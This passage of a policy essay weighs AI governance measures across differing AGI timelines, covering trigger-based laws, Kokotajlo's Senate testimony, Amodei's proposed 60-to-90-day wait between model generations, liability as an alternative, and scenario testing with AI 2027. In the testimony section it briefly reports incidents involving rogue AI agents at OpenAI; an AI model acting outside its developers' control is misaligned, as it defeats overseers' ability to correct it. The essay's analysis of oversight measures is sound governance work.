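People who disagree about dates by decades already support much of the top half of this table. *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, a joint essay by the two camps published in the magazine Asterisk in late 2025, says that AI will remain a normal technology until strong AGI arrives, and that strong AGI in the near future would not be normal. It also says that nobody has solved alignment, that AI should not control critical systems, and that a secret intelligence explosion would be bad. Both camps favour transparency, audits and governments with enough expertise to follow what AI companies are doing. This is good evidence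 that such measures make sense on any timeline. The agreement is about principles, though, and the two camps would probably disagree about a proposal to restrict research itself.

### Triggers, and why they can come too late

A government can decide in advance what evidence would lead it to adopt measures that make sense only on some timelines. Sarma and colleagues suggest using different evidence for different policies. Security rules should depend on what a model can do in tests, because a model that can help design a pathogen is dangerous before anyone sells it. Help for workers can wait until job losses actually occur, provided the system for delivering it already exists.

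The RAND team gives two examples of events that should make planners reconsider long timelines: AI that completes software projects lasting several weeks on its own, and AI that substantially automates more than half of AI research. The second may be close, since Claude already led about a quarter of Anthropic's AI research and development by August 2026. But "led" may not mean the same thing as "substantially automated", and a company could spend months debating the difference.

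The same researchers warn against treating such indicators as automatic triggers. AI has already passed professional examinations and other thresholds that once seemed remarkable, and none of them alone changed policy much. A modest automatic response might work better than a drastic one. For example, crossing a threshold could require the company to open its records to an outside evaluator within 30 days, and officials could decide on anything stronger after seeing the results.

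Delay is the other problem. If Congress needs 18 months to pass a law after an SAR appears, and TED-AI follows the SAR in six months, the law would come a year after the event it was meant to prepare for. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei (2026) similarly writes that Congress can take several years to act. He says safety advocates therefore concentrated on transparency laws, export controls on chips and data about jobs, which keep options open and allow a faster reaction later. He no longer considers these enough. A legislature can avoid much of the delay by passing the law in advance and writing the trigger into it.

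### Three proposals from autumn 2026

On 30 September 2026, Kokotajlo told a Senate subcommittee that he saw about a 50% chance of AI companies automating the whole research process by the end of 2028. In *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*, he asked for much more transparency, and complained that METR had been able to investigate only one of several incidents involving rogue AI agents at OpenAI, with six days on the premises. He also wanted companies to move computing power away from automating AI research. He cited estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic each use around half of their computing power for AI research and development, and gave 10% as an example of a lower share.

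The first request makes sense even if his forecast is wrong, but the second depends much more on the forecast. Under Greenblatt's formula, cutting research compute to a fifth would slow software progress to 0.2^0.45, or about 48%, of its previous speed. Progress would slow further if the cut also left AI researchers with fewer chips to run on. Slowing progress this much would be a large loss if AGI is far away. Kokotajlo also proposed testing whether companies mean what they say about slowing down by checking whether their progress towards automating research has visibly slowed.

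Liu (2026) reports in *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* that senators at the hearing disagreed about whether slowing AI would give China the lead. This worry applies mainly to the cut in computing power, since a company can let evaluators in without slowing down much.

Two months later, Amodei (2026) outlined possible legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, with five elements: risk assessments, testing and audits, evaluators inside companies, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing the frontier. He opposes a general pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026), a summary of Axios reporting, says his plan includes a wait of 60 to 90 days before a new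 model helps develop the next one. He also suggested letting the government block training or releases.

The 90-day wait would have little effect if progress stays gradual but would slow a fast takeoff a great deal, without anyone having to predict one. If a company builds a new model once a year, the wait lengthens the cycle by at most a quarter. If AI researchers cut the cycle to one month, the same wait makes it up to four times as long. The real delay would be shorter in both cases, because staff could keep working with the older model.

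David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning companies shape the rules to protect themselves from competitors. The objection is stronger against the plan's audits and risk assessments than against its speed limit on the most advanced models. Audits and risk assessments cost a small company proportionally more than they cost Anthropic, unless the law exempts small companies. The speed limit mostly restrains Anthropic and its closest rivals, which gives the companies behind them time to catch up.

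Sacks had offered an alternative in September. He thinks product liability should discipline AI companies, rather than government approval of models (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*). Liability doesn't require a forecast of when AGI will arrive, because a company pays only if its product causes harm. It works badly for harm that is too large for any company to pay for, or that happens before a court can decide the case. Congress could adopt both liability and a waiting period.

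Any of this would have to happen quickly to matter by 2028. In *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, Stanton (2026) expects more interest in regulation after Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January, but thinks the White House may resist.

### Trying out a rule inside a story

Researchers can use a scenario to test a policy as well as a forecast. They put the proposed policy into a detailed story and work out what each company and government would do next, a method Kokotajlo calls "scenario scrutiny."

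Amodei's waiting period is a good candidate. In AI 2027, extra training raises Agent-3's research multiplier from 4 to 10 in three months, and OpenBrain doesn't call the result a new model. A waiting period that applied only to new models could miss that whole increase, so the law would need to cover large improvements to existing models too.

By August in the story, OpenBrain leads its Chinese rival by only two months, so a 90-day wait would use up the entire lead. Either China would have to accept a similar rule, the United States would have to accept falling behind for a while, or OpenBrain would have to prevent the theft that made the race so close. The exercise is useful even if these numbers are wrong, because it shows that the length of an acceptable wait depends on the size of the lead, which researchers can study and companies can protect.

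### Questions to ask of any scenario

- Is it a prediction, one possibility among several, or a recommendation?
- What exactly has to exist by the date given, and who would judge whether it does?
- Is the date a mode, a median or a deliberately fast case, and what probability goes with it? Redwood Research found this unclear even in Anthropic's own prediction of powerful AI by early 2027.
- What does the author assume about chips, money and deliberate slowdowns?
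- Which step makes the most difference to the result, and what is the evidence for that step in particular?
- Which details could change without changing the ending?
- What should happen in the next six months if the scenario is roughly right, and what would count against it?
- Which decision would the scenario change, and how costly would that decision be if the scenario were wrong?
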